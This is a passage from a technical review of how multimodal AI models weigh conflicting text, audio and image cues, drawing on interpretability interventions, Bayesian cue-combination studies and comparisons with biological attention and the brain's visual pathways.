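The original models obeyed both instructions too rarely for the researchers to locate the relevant layers, so the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the task. Applying the resulting vectors to the original models gave better control over which source those models followed. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the direction from nothing, but it doesn't show that the original models normally make the choice along it, because the researchers had trained $u$ specifically to change answers. The relevant layers were at different depths in different architectures, so a layer that works in one model may not work in another.

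### Speech against a wrong transcript

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, adapted Billa's questions about recordings and wrong transcripts to study the internal components of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They looked for a text circuit and an audio circuit, each a set of heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance on one modality. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect from gradients. They kept the smallest set that recovered at least 80% of the effect, which was 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

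They then replaced a circuit's activations with averages, at the text positions for the text circuit and at the audio positions for the audio circuit. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen2-Audio gave the audio's answer rather than the text's.

| Altered detail | Unchanged | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 33 | 82 | 13 | 45 |
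| Negation | 40 | 67 | 45 | 55 |
| Number | 44 | 85 | 13 | 45 |
| Time | 37 | 79 | 16 | 50 |

Removing the text circuit made the model follow the audio much more often. The same change raised Ultravox's rate of following the audio to between 81% and 95%. The audio's content was therefore still available when the models answered from the text. Removing the audio circuit usually had the opposite effect, though not for negation in Qwen2-Audio.

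Cho and colleagues describe this as the text circuit actively suppressing the audio, but the experiment shows only that the two inputs compete. Removing the circuit at the text positions removes much of the model's information about the transcript. With only two options, a model without the transcript's answer will tend to give the audio's answer, even if the text never affected the audio pathway.

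The researchers also tried to strengthen the audio's influence without removing anything. Their method, back-patching, saves the audio tokens' states from a late layer and inserts them into an earlier layer in a second run. Averaged over eight languages, it raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. The main tests used synthetic speech. With natural recordings, the gains fell to 13 points for Qwen2-Audio and 2 for Ultravox.

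The best layers for the transfer varied with the language and the type of conflict. In Qwen2-Audio, the best transfer was from layer 15 to layer 4 for English adjectives and from layer 31 to layer 0 for Arabic negations. One fixed path, from layer 31 to layer 3, still helped on average. Cho and colleagues treat 50% as a balanced reference, but it is not necessarily correct. If the transcript is always wrong, the model should follow the audio every time.

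### When information takes another path

A stream may still matter when a knockout changes nothing, because its content may reach the answer by another path. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the last token in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the model produces its answer, doesn't need to attend to the image because it can get the visual information from the text tokens, which have already taken it in. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the image did the most damage. An investigator who blocked only the direct path would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the image.

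Blocking the second half of this indirect route, from the text tokens to the last token, caused much smaller losses. The researchers suggest that visual information may have travelled through special tokens in the prompt, which they had not blocked. *From Vision to Language* deals with this problem by dividing the prompt into regions and blocking each region's attention to the video separately.

In *ViCA* (2026), blocking attention from text to image in every layer lowered performance by 53.8% across nine benchmarks. Blocking it in only eight early and middle layers lowered performance by 37.0%, and blocking it in all the other layers lowered it by 6.5%. These two losses add up to 43.5%, less than the loss from blocking every layer, so each group of layers can partly make up for the other.

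A token may also carry information from more than one modality. Song and colleagues found that image tokens encode which object the question is about. They calculated the average difference between an object's tokens when the question referred to it and when it didn't, then added this difference to another object's tokens. In a picture with one green shape, adding the difference to the tokens of a shape of another colour could make the model count two green shapes. The interventions succeeded in about 60% of counting questions and nearly always in two other tasks, while random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. Blocking attention to the image tokens would therefore remove some information that came from the question, as well as information from the picture.

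A vector taken from one task usually worked on others, but the one taken from questions about position transferred poorly to counting. As with the router head on CUB-Color, an internal component that controls one task may not control another, so a claim about what a model relies on needs to be tested on the inputs the claim will be applied to.

Interventions also put the network into states that may never occur in normal use. For example, a head's output may be multiplied by ten, and Ortu and colleagues' scaled attention weights no longer sum to 1. If the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of a stream's content or the later layers' response to an unfamiliar state. Controls with random heads or random vectors help rule out general damage. Patching from real runs keeps each copied state realistic, but its combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

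Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues checked back-patching on a 30-billion-parameter model, but only in English. The methods require access to internal states, so outside researchers can't use them on commercial models available only through an interface and have to rely on changing the inputs instead.

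## Whether models weigh cues by reliability as people do

When the answer in a cue-conflict test is a number, such as a length or a position, a model's answer can fall between the values the two cues indicate, and where it falls shows how much weight each cue received. Psychologists have used such tests to show that people give more weight to the more reliable cue. Three recent studies applied the idea to models. Most of the models shifted their answers toward the more reliable cue, as people do, but often by less than the ideal amount.

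### The rule for combining two estimates

Suppose two cues give estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same quantity, and their errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The reliability of a cue is one divided by its variance. If the errors are independent, the weighted average with the lowest variance weights each cue in proportion to its reliability:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} \qquad\qquad \hat s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

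If two cues give estimates of 10 and 15 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11, and its variance is 0.8, lower than the variance of 1 for the better cue alone. A plain average would give 12.5 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the second cue.

A full test checks both the weights and the variance, because the weights alone don't prove that someone is combining the cues. A person who followed the first cue 80% of the time and the second cue the rest of the time would also average 11, but their answers would jump between roughly 10 and 15, with a variance of 5.6.

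Besides improving precision, combining cues lets one cue substitute for another that is missing or degraded (Ernst, 2006).

### The experiment on sight and touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of this rule in 2002. Four people judged the height of a simulated ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back against their hand. Each presentation lasted one second.

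The researchers first measured each sense alone by asking which of two ridges was taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which people judged the taller ridge correctly 84% of the time. For touch it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight it was about 4% when the dots were clean and 20% when the researchers scattered them most in depth. Since a threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimate, the predicted weight for sight is

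$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{T_{\text{touch}}^2}{T_{\text{sight}}^2 + T_{\text{touch}}^2}$$

With these thresholds, the weight is about 0.82 for the clean dots and 0.15 for the noisiest ones.

People then saw and felt ridges at the same time. For some ridges, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. The researchers looked for the ordinary ridge that seemed as tall as each of these. If a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall matched an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, for example, sight had a weight of (57 − 52)/(58 − 52) = 0.83.

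The measured weights were close to the predictions, and the weight on vision fell as the dots became noisier. The thresholds for sight and touch together were also close to the predicted values, which are lower than the thresholds for either sense alone. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, people must have set the weights within the one-second presentation. None of the four participants reported noticing a conflict. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the test from size to shape.

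The result offered an explanation for earlier findings that sight usually dominates touch. The rule gives sight nearly all the weight whenever it is much more precise than touch, so sight can dominate without having a special status in the brain.

### Adapting the test to models

An investigator can run the same experiment on a model in four steps:

1. Give the model each cue alone, at several levels of noise, and measure its errors.
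2. Calculate the ideal weights from those errors.
3. Give the model both cues, with a small disagreement between them.
4. Estimate the actual weights from its answers and compare them with the ideal ones.

If the image shows a marker at 0.60, the text gives its position as 0.50, and the model answers 0.58, the image's weight on that trial is (0.58 − 0.50)/(0.60 − 0.50) = 0.8. In practice, the investigator fits one weight to many trials.

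The errors in the first step don't mean quite the same thing for a model as for a person. A person's estimate of the same ridge varies between looks, but a model that always picks its most probable answer gives essentially the same answer to the same input. Its measured unreliability comes from differences between stimuli, and may include a consistent bias that averaging can't remove.

### Two versions of the same stimulus

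*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, December 2025) compared nine models on three tasks that used both images and text. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The text was a drawing made of typed characters or, for the path, a written description. The image and the text always showed the same stimulus, with no deliberate conflict between them. The researchers tried to predict each model's answers when it had both inputs from its answers when it had only one.

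Ma and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the error of an ideal weighted average by the model's own error, so a value above 1 means the model did better than the average. They used two versions of the ideal average. One gives more weight to inputs for which the model's answers vary less, which could reward a model for giving nearly the same answer every time. The other corrects each input's estimates against the true values and allows for correlated errors.

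GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its inputs inefficiently. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. The ideal weight on the image is therefore only about 0.0025, but the image still affected the model's answers. If the errors are independent, even a weight of 0.1 on the image would raise the error from 0.01 to about 0.022, so the low efficiency doesn't mean that GPT-5 Mini relied heavily on the image.

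The researchers also tested whether models relied more on the usual range of values when the current stimulus became less reliable or when they had more information about that range. GPT-5 Mini's published task scores add up to 11.9 on a scale from −15 to 15, the highest total of the nine models. It adjusted in the right direction more consistently than the others, even though it combined text and images poorly.

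Llama-4 Maverick had lower errors than the ideal weighted average. This is possible because that average is the best *linear* combination, and models can also combine inputs nonlinearly. A more flexible statistical model predicted Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average did. One input may also help the model read the other, for example if the text indicates roughly where to look in the image. The researchers say that Maverick's efficiency exceeds that of some biological systems, including humans, but this compares Maverick with people in earlier experiments on different tasks. The study's own human participants provided a baseline for accuracy and general behaviour, not for cue combination.

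On the line-ratio task, many of the models gave the image less weight when the researchers blurred it.

### A marker and a sentence that disagree

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, September 2026) followed the sight-and-touch experiment more closely. Six open models estimated the position of a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob, with six levels of width and noise. A sentence gave the position exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", also with six levels of precision. On conflict trials, the positions given by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

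The researchers compared the actual and ideal weights across all 36 combinations of noise levels. A slope of 1 for actual against ideal weights means that a model's weights changed with reliability exactly as much as they should, and a slope of 0 means that they didn't change with reliability at all.

| Model | Slope if the sentence has Gaussian errors | Slope if the sentence sets hard limits |
|---|---|---|
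| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave more weight to the image when it was relatively more reliable. How close they came to the ideal depends on how the investigator interprets the sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks almost perfect if the sentence means that values near the middle of the range are most likely, but falls short by nearly a third if it means that every value in the range is equally likely and no value outside it is possible. The second reading fits the wording better.

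The average weights also don't show how often the models copied the text. Between 39% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often means that the model copied the text most of the time and read the image otherwise. This behavior is more like that of the person who switches between cues than that of the people in the sight-and-touch experiment, whose thresholds improved when they had both cues.

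When the researchers removed the ruler from the image, the models located the marker poorly from the image alone, with errors of 0.07 to 0.55 depending on the model and the noise. The ideal weight on the image was then 0.02 to 0.20 on average, but five of the models gave it only 0.00 to 0.07. They mostly ignored the imprecise cue instead of giving it a small weight. With a clean image and an exact sentence, by contrast, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, which the researchers consider too high.

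The models adjusted how they weighted the cues even when the prompt didn't tell them to combine them, with slopes between 0.21 and 0.71 for the five models tested this way. However, four of the six models use language models from the Qwen family, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

### Reliability or usefulness in training

A model might also learn to ignore even a reliable cue because it didn't need the cue in training. Xie and Alanwar tested this with robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They placed a simulated robot in a familiar scene and gave it an instruction for a different task that was possible there.

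The policy OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of cases when the training scenes had supported ten different goals, so that only the instruction identified the task. When the arrangement of objects had been enough to identify the task in training, it followed a new instruction in at most 1% of cases. The instruction was equally clear both times, so its reliability can't explain the difference. Another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, followed the instruction in 97% of cases after the first kind of training and 28% after the second. After the second kind, it completed neither the instructed task nor the one from training in 42% of cases.

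Another experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers trained a policy with a coloured square in the corner of every frame that identified the task, which should have made the instruction unnecessary. But the policy still completed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the square. Their explanation is that the model could already use the instruction, so training gave it no reason to learn the new cue.

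### Conflicting answers as evidence

Answers such as "blue" and "grey" have no midpoint, but a model can still add up the evidence for each. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman tested this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (October 2026), using 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes. Each question came with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, using six levels of blur and six of word replacement.

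They measured how strongly a model favoured the text's answer over the image's, in log-odds. Let $\pi_0$ be this preference when the model sees only the question. The text's evidence $e_T$ is how much the preference changes when the text is added alone, and the image's evidence $e_V$ is the same for the image. The predicted preference with both is

$$\hat s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

A blurred image provides weaker evidence, so $e_V$ already reflects reliability. An observer that treats the inputs as independent and has no bias would have $\beta_T = \beta_V = 1$. The $\beta$ weights measure how much of each input's separate effect remains when both are present, which differs from what the weights in the averaging rule measure.

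The researchers fitted the weights on examples where at most one input was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new examples where both inputs were degraded. The middle columns give $R^2$, the share of variation in the preferences that each rule explained, averaged over the three sets of questions. The last column gives the range of $\beta_T/\beta_V$ across those sets.

| Model | Follow the more confident input | Both weights equal to 1 | Fitted weights | Text weight ÷ image weight |
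|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 |

The rule with fitted weights did best, so the models' preferences usually reflected both inputs. The same weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well when the researchers instead blacked out pixels and rewrote the passages to be less conclusive.

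Separating evidence from weight helps explain why a model can follow the text without being biased towards it. On the street scenes, Qwen3.5-4B got average evidence of 4.77 from the text and 1.65 from the image. It gave the image more weight (0.71, against 0.48 for the text), but the text still contributed more (2.27, against 1.17). On documents, where the image evidence was stronger than on street scenes, the contributions were nearly equal (2.36 and 2.48). Text provided stronger evidence than images for every model and every set of questions, probably because a passage states its answer outright. Barua and colleagues argue that stronger text evidence may also explain much of the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported.

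The evidence scores are only a proxy for the models' actual answers. When the models reasoned freely before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the measured preference in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options didn't affect the choice.

### When the cues come from different sources

People don't combine every pair of cues. If a voice comes from the left and the only visible face is far to the right, a listener may conclude that somebody else is speaking. Xie and Alanwar describe the standard explanation, Bayesian causal inference, in which the brain estimates the probability that both signals come from one source and combines them more when that probability is higher.

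Let $p$ be the probability that two cues have the same source. The best estimate of the first cue's source is then

$$\hat s_1 = p\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) + (1-p)\,x_1$$

The probability $p$ falls as the cues move apart. Suppose that a shared source and separate sources are equally likely beforehand, and that each source can be anywhere in a range of width $R = 100$. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}}\;e^{-(x_1-x_2)^2/2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}$$

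The table uses the same standard deviations as before, 1 and 2, with the first cue fixed at 10.

| Second cue | Always combined | Probability of a shared source | With causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.4 | 0.92 | 10.37 |
| 15 | 11.0 | 0.59 | 10.59 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 0.001 | 10.00 |

If a rule always combines the cues, the second cue shifts the estimate further as the gap between them widens, whereas with causal inference the shift grows at first and then disappears.

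In the sight-and-touch experiment, the seen and felt heights differed by no more than about 11%, a gap small enough for people to combine the two senses. Ernst and Banks noted that people might have discounted one sense if the gap had been larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the sights and touches also coincided in space, which makes it more plausible that they came from a shared source.

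None of the three model studies tests causal inference. Ma and colleagues always showed the same stimulus in both inputs, and Xie and Alanwar told the models that both cues described the same marker. Barua and colleagues used conflicts large enough to suggest separate sources, but they didn't vary how likely the image and passage were to belong together, and their additive rule has no term for that likelihood. A direct test would be to widen the gap between two numerical cues step by step, leave open whether they refer to the same object, and ask the model for the value from one source. If the model uses causal inference, the other cue's influence should rise and then fall as the gap widens.

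### What similar weights show

A model can weight cues as people do without using the same mechanism. Ernst and Banks suggested that the brain might not calculate variances. If one group of neurons responds to the seen height and another to the felt height, multiplying their patterns of activity gives a peak closer to that of the more sharply tuned group, which matches the rule. A model could produce similar average weights by copying the text on some trials and reading the image on others. Ma and colleagues say that their evidence is about behaviour and that explaining the mechanism would take further analysis.

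The ideal weights are also correct only if the errors are independent. That is a reasonable assumption for an eye and a hand, which have separate receptors. A multimodal language model processes both inputs with the same layers, so a preference for round numbers, for example, could push both estimates in the same direction. If the errors have covariance $c$, the ideal weight for the first cue becomes

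$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c}$$

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a correlation of 0.5 makes $c = 1$, so the ideal weights are 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that ignored the second cue would be correct, but by the standard formula it would seem to be neglecting useful information. One of the two ideals that Ma and colleagues used allows for such correlations, but the ideal weights in the marker experiment don't.

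Barua and colleagues tested whether the cues are independent by adding an interaction between text and image evidence to their rule. The interaction raised $R^2$ by at most 0.001, which they take as support for independence. But correlated cues can also follow an additive rule. For two equally reliable cues with Gaussian errors and a correlation of 0.5, the best rule adds their evidence with a weight of 0.67 each. The fitted weights were all below 1, between 0.43 and 0.93, as they would be if the models allowed for shared errors, but measurement noise could also lower them. When the researchers fitted the rule to averages instead of individual examples, the weights for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma3-4B were mostly close to 1, while Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash still gave the text clearly less weight than the image.

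All these comparisons also assume that a model interprets a cue the same way whether it appears alone or with another cue. In an experiment with recoloured objects, Xie and Alanwar predicted the models' answers by combining the models' separately measured expectations about an object's colour with their reading of the image. The predicted probabilities were off by up to 0.32 even for objects with no usual colour, where expectations shouldn't matter, so they didn't compare the models with an ideal observer on that task.

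## Where comparisons with biological attention and the two visual pathways break down

Researchers compare a transformer's attention with attention in people and monkeys, and they compare networks that have separate appearance and motion branches with the brain's two visual pathways. In *An Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Attention for Action Recognition*, Sudhakaran and Lanz (2019) liken the attention in their video networks to top-down attention in primates, and their separate streams for different groups of features to parallel pathways in the visual system. These comparisons have suggested useful designs, but they can lead to wrong conclusions about what drove a decision. For example, someone might conclude that a model missed a sound because its attention was on the picture, or that a branch detects motion because it resembles a part of the brain that does.

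### How objects compete in the visual system

The brain can process only a small part of what reaches the eye at any moment. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, trace this limit partly to receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene where a stimulus can make it respond. Near the centre of gaze, receptive fields are typically about 0.2 degrees wide in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and about 3 degrees wide in V4, an intermediate area. They reach about 25 degrees in the part of the inferior temporal cortex where cells respond to whole objects. Several objects can therefore fall within one cell's field, which may make its response ambiguous. For example, a colour-sensitive cell might respond the same way to one red object as to two yellow ones.

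Desimone and Duncan argue that objects compete for these cells and that attention is whatever biases the competition. Their main evidence is an experiment that Moran and Desimone published in 1985. Monkeys judged a target at one location and ignored a distractor at another. When both were in the receptive field of a cell in V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, the cell responded almost as if only the target were there. When one of them was outside the field, attention did not affect the response.

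In 1999, Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured the competition more directly. While a monkey attended elsewhere, adding a second stimulus to a cell's receptive field typically moved the cell's response towards its response to the second stimulus alone. Attending to one of the two then moved the response towards the level for that stimulus alone. A weighted average describes this pattern:

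$$r_{\text{pair}} = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$$

Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second for one stimulus and 10 times for another. When both appear with equal weights, it fires 25 times a second. If attention to the first stimulus raises its weight $w$ to 0.9, the rate becomes 37, and if attention to the second lowers $w$ to 0.1, the rate becomes 13.

Attention can also make a cell fire more when the attended stimulus is the only one in its receptive field, according to several studies cited in *Biased competition through variations in amplitude of γ-oscillations*. This is a change of gain, which multiplies the response, so a gain of 1.2 would raise 40 spikes a second to 48. Moran and Desimone saw no such effect, but they used only one distractor, and Desimone and Duncan suggest that attention plays a larger role in more crowded scenes. Desimone (1998) argues that even these increases are best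 understood as part of a competition among all the stimuli in view to control behaviour.

Goals and salient events can both bias the competition. In one experiment that Desimone and Duncan describe, monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then looked at whichever of two pictures matched it. Cells in the inferior temporal cortex that preferred the remembered picture were already more active during the wait. When the two pictures appeared, each one at first activated the cells that preferred it, but within 200 milliseconds the cells that preferred the wrong picture were much less active. The monkey's eyes moved about 100 milliseconds later. Salient events attract attention automatically, without any such goal. Examples are an odd item in a uniform display, a sudden movement, and the sound of one's own name in a noisy room.

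### Softmax attention and competition

For two tokens, the output of an attention head has the same form as the equation for the pair of stimuli:

$$o = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_2$$

Softmax attention weights sum to 1, so tokens compete with each other as stimuli do in biological attention. This is the closest match between the two kinds of attention, but it doesn't extend to gain. Biological attention strengthens a cell's response even to a single stimulus. When only one token is available, softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query is, so attention can't strengthen its effect.

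A larger difference is that human attention has limited capacity. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, describe a well-known experiment in which half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that its attention extracts relationships between tokens rather than compensating for a processing limit. Each head also has its own attention weights, so a token that gets almost no weight in one head may get most of the weight in another.

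Information that a head skips also stays in the model. Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so later layers can still attend to that token. Selvakumar and colleagues could read words for many of the sounds from audio tokens that received almost no attention. Low attention therefore doesn't mean the model failed to process the sound.

Like a transformer, the brain doesn't discard everything it ignores. In Moran and Desimone's experiment, attention had no effect on V1 cells, although the target and distractor never shared a V1 receptive field. Desimone and Duncan note that objects people have been told to ignore often still activate a response. But unlike the brain's attention, a transformer's attention doesn't have to weaken the information it ignores.

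### Goals in brains and prompts

A question in the prompt can affect a transformer's attention somewhat as a goal affects a person's. The learned matrices are fixed after training, but the model recalculates its attention weights for every input, and the question is part of the input. In the experiment by Lietzow and colleagues, the important heads in the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models put a higher share of their attention on the image when the question was about the picture. Zhao and colleagues therefore understate the prompt's effect when they say that attention in transformers depends only on training and the input data, without the top-down control that people have.

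A question can act like a goal only where the model's connections allow. In many language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a question placed after a picture can't change how the model processes the picture's tokens, only how later tokens use them. A monkey's goal affected its visual cells before the pictures appeared. The closest equivalent in a model is to put the question before the picture, as Song and colleagues did when they found that image tokens encoded which object the question was about.

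Researchers sometimes call a mechanism top-down even when it doesn't depend on a goal. Sudhakaran and Lanz run each video frame through a network trained to recognise objects, take the highest-scoring object category, and give more weight to the regions that support it. They say this has "some analogy" to top-down attention in primates, which selects regions according to goals and internal bias. But the resulting attention map depends only on the frame and on what the object network learned earlier, so it would be the same whether the task was to identify the action or to read a sign on the wall. For Desimone and Duncan, top-down bias comes from the needs of the current task, so by their criterion this is not top-down control.

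### The case for a shared function

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, acknowledge that biological and artificial attention may have quite different mechanisms, but argue that attention in either system is about "selecting some features to have a greater influence over downstream information processing". On this view, ideas about what attention is for can transfer between the two systems even if ideas about neurons can't.

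Farrell and colleagues tested one such idea, that an agent benefits from a simplified model of its own attention. They trained small image classifiers with transformer attention, some of which also learned to predict their own attention. Each classifier then had to judge whether a set of attention values came from another network or had been scrambled. Those with the self-model were more accurate, and their own attention was easier for other networks to judge. The improvement appeared only in tasks that involved judging or predicting other networks' attention, so Farrell and colleagues conclude that a general increase in complexity did not cause it.

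The experiment supports using ideas about function as hypotheses. It doesn't show that the tokens with the highest weights had the most influence, and an investigator studying a particular decision needs to know which tokens did.

### Where people look and where models attend

The result of directly comparing human and model attention depends on which property is measured. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Twenty-seven of the people described what a person in each photograph was paying attention to, and the other 22 described the whole scene. The researchers trained four models to write captions for the same two tasks. Each model combined an image encoder, either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with a text generator,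 either a transformer or an older recurrent network called an LSTM.

The models' attention maps had one value for each of 196 patches in a photograph. The researchers enlarged these maps to the resolution of the gaze maps and measured the agreement between the two by rank correlation. The first two columns of the table give this agreement as a percentage of the average agreement between two people. The third gives the effective number of patches that received attention. The last gives the correlation between the maps for the two tasks, so a lower number means attention changed more with the task.

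| | Match to gaze, social task (%) | Match to gaze, scene description (%) | Patches attended | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| CNN + LSTM | 88.8 | 89.0 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT + LSTM | 81.3 | 82.5 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN + transformer | 73.8 | 60.3 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| ViT + transformer | 56.6 | 46.8 | 121–148 | 0.35 |

The LSTM models matched human gaze best, but they spread their attention almost evenly over the picture. This is possible because the measure uses only the order of the weights, not their size. A patch weighted 0.0052 ranks above one weighted 0.0050, just as it would if the weights were 0.5 and 0.01. The transformer models focused their attention more, though still much less than people did. The transformers' attention also changed more between tasks than people's gaze did.

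The percentages look high partly because people don't agree much. The average correlation between two people was 0.27 on the social task and 0.25 on the description task, so the best model's 89% on the social task is a correlation of only 0.24. On the description task, a standard formula for visual salience that uses no information about captions did as well as the best trained model. The scores also favour the transformers, since theirs come from whichever of 32 heads best matched human gaze. The choice of head was cross-validated, but no one checked whether that head affected the caption.

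Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had looked at about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. They expected the best match in the parietal cortex, which helps to assign priority to locations, but it matched worst of the four regions they tested, behind early visual cortex and the regions involved in recognising objects. The type of image encoder affected the match with brain activity and the type of text generator had no overall effect, whereas for gaze the text generator had mattered most. The mismatch might be due to the task, because the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and judged whether they had seen it before.

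The researchers note two further limitations. The transformer and LSTM text generators differed in size as well as design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of design. Also, people must look around a photograph to find out what it contains, whereas a model receives all 196 patches at once. A diffuse map may match human gaze well only because it covers the places people explored before they knew what to describe.

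### Two accounts of the visual pathways

The comparison between video networks and the brain's visual pathways depends on which account of the pathways one uses. In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin divided them by the kind of information they carry. Both pathways start in V1. The ventral pathway, often called the "what" pathway, runs to the inferior temporal cortex and serves object recognition. The dorsal pathway, often called the "where" pathway, runs to the posterior parietal cortex and serves spatial perception.

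In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), Melvyn Goodale and David Milner divided the two visual pathways by use. They proposed that the ventral pathway identifies objects and the dorsal pathway guides movements such as grasping. On this account, both pathways use the size and shape of a cup, the ventral pathway to recognise it and the dorsal pathway to open the hand by the right amount.

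The strongest evidence for this division comes from patients with brain damage. In *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, Goodale, Meenan and colleagues compared two patients with opposite problems. One, with damage to the ventral pathway, couldn't tell objects of different shapes apart but placed her fingers on them correctly when she picked them up. The other, with damage to the dorsal pathway, could tell the shapes apart but placed her fingers badly. Because the patients failed at opposite tasks, the results can't be explained by one task simply being harder than the other.

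Goodale and Westwood report in *An evolving view of duplex vision* that, in experiments with healthy people, visually guided actions are largely unaffected by illusions that change how an object looks.

Neither account implies that the pathways work in isolation. Desimone and Duncan argue that the ventral pathway also carries information about location. Cells in V4 have receptive fields at particular places in the scene, and even in the inferior temporal cortex many cells respond more strongly to an object in one place than in another. Goodale and Westwood call the pathways "separate but interacting". According to a summary of Goodale's work in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, the ventral pathway helps to choose the object and the action, and the dorsal pathway then controls the movement. Milner and Goodale (2007) say that later experiments prompted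 them to sharpen their original concepts.

### Why appearance and motion branches are a poor match

Video networks with two branches differ from the brain's pathways in several ways that matter for attribution.

| | Brain's pathways | Two-stream network of 2014 | SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Both start in V1, with different mixtures of signals from the eye | A single frame for one branch, optical flow for the other | Colour frames at a low and a high rate |
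| Purpose | Recognition, and either location or the control of movement | Both branches name the action | Both branches name the action |
| Learned from | Evolution and experience with many tasks | Action labels | Action labels |
| Connections | In both directions | None before the final predictions | From fast to slow only |

SlowFast's inputs resemble those of the biological pathways more closely than the 2014 network's do. The dorsal pathway gets much of its input from cells in the eye that respond quickly but with little spatial detail, while the ventral pathway gets more of its input from cells that respond more slowly but with finer detail. SlowFast's fast and slow branches differ in a similar way. In the 2014 network, the motion branch instead receives flow fields that a separate program has calculated, and these contain no colour.

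The most serious difference is in purpose. Naming an action is a recognition task, which either account would assign largely to the ventral pathway. Neither branch has to guide movement, and a network that averages its features over the whole frame before classifying them doesn't have to output the location of anything. A motion branch is therefore not a "where" branch, and even less an "action" branch in Goodale and Milner's sense. The word "action" adds to the confusion because Goodale and Milner use it for a movement to be performed, while in action recognition it means an activity to be recognised.

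Removing a branch shows the same mismatch. Damage to one of the brain's visual pathways can remove one ability and leave another nearly intact. In the 2014 network, however, either branch alone could do the whole task fairly well. The branches held overlapping evidence for one task rather than specialising in different tasks.

### Bodies and backgrounds

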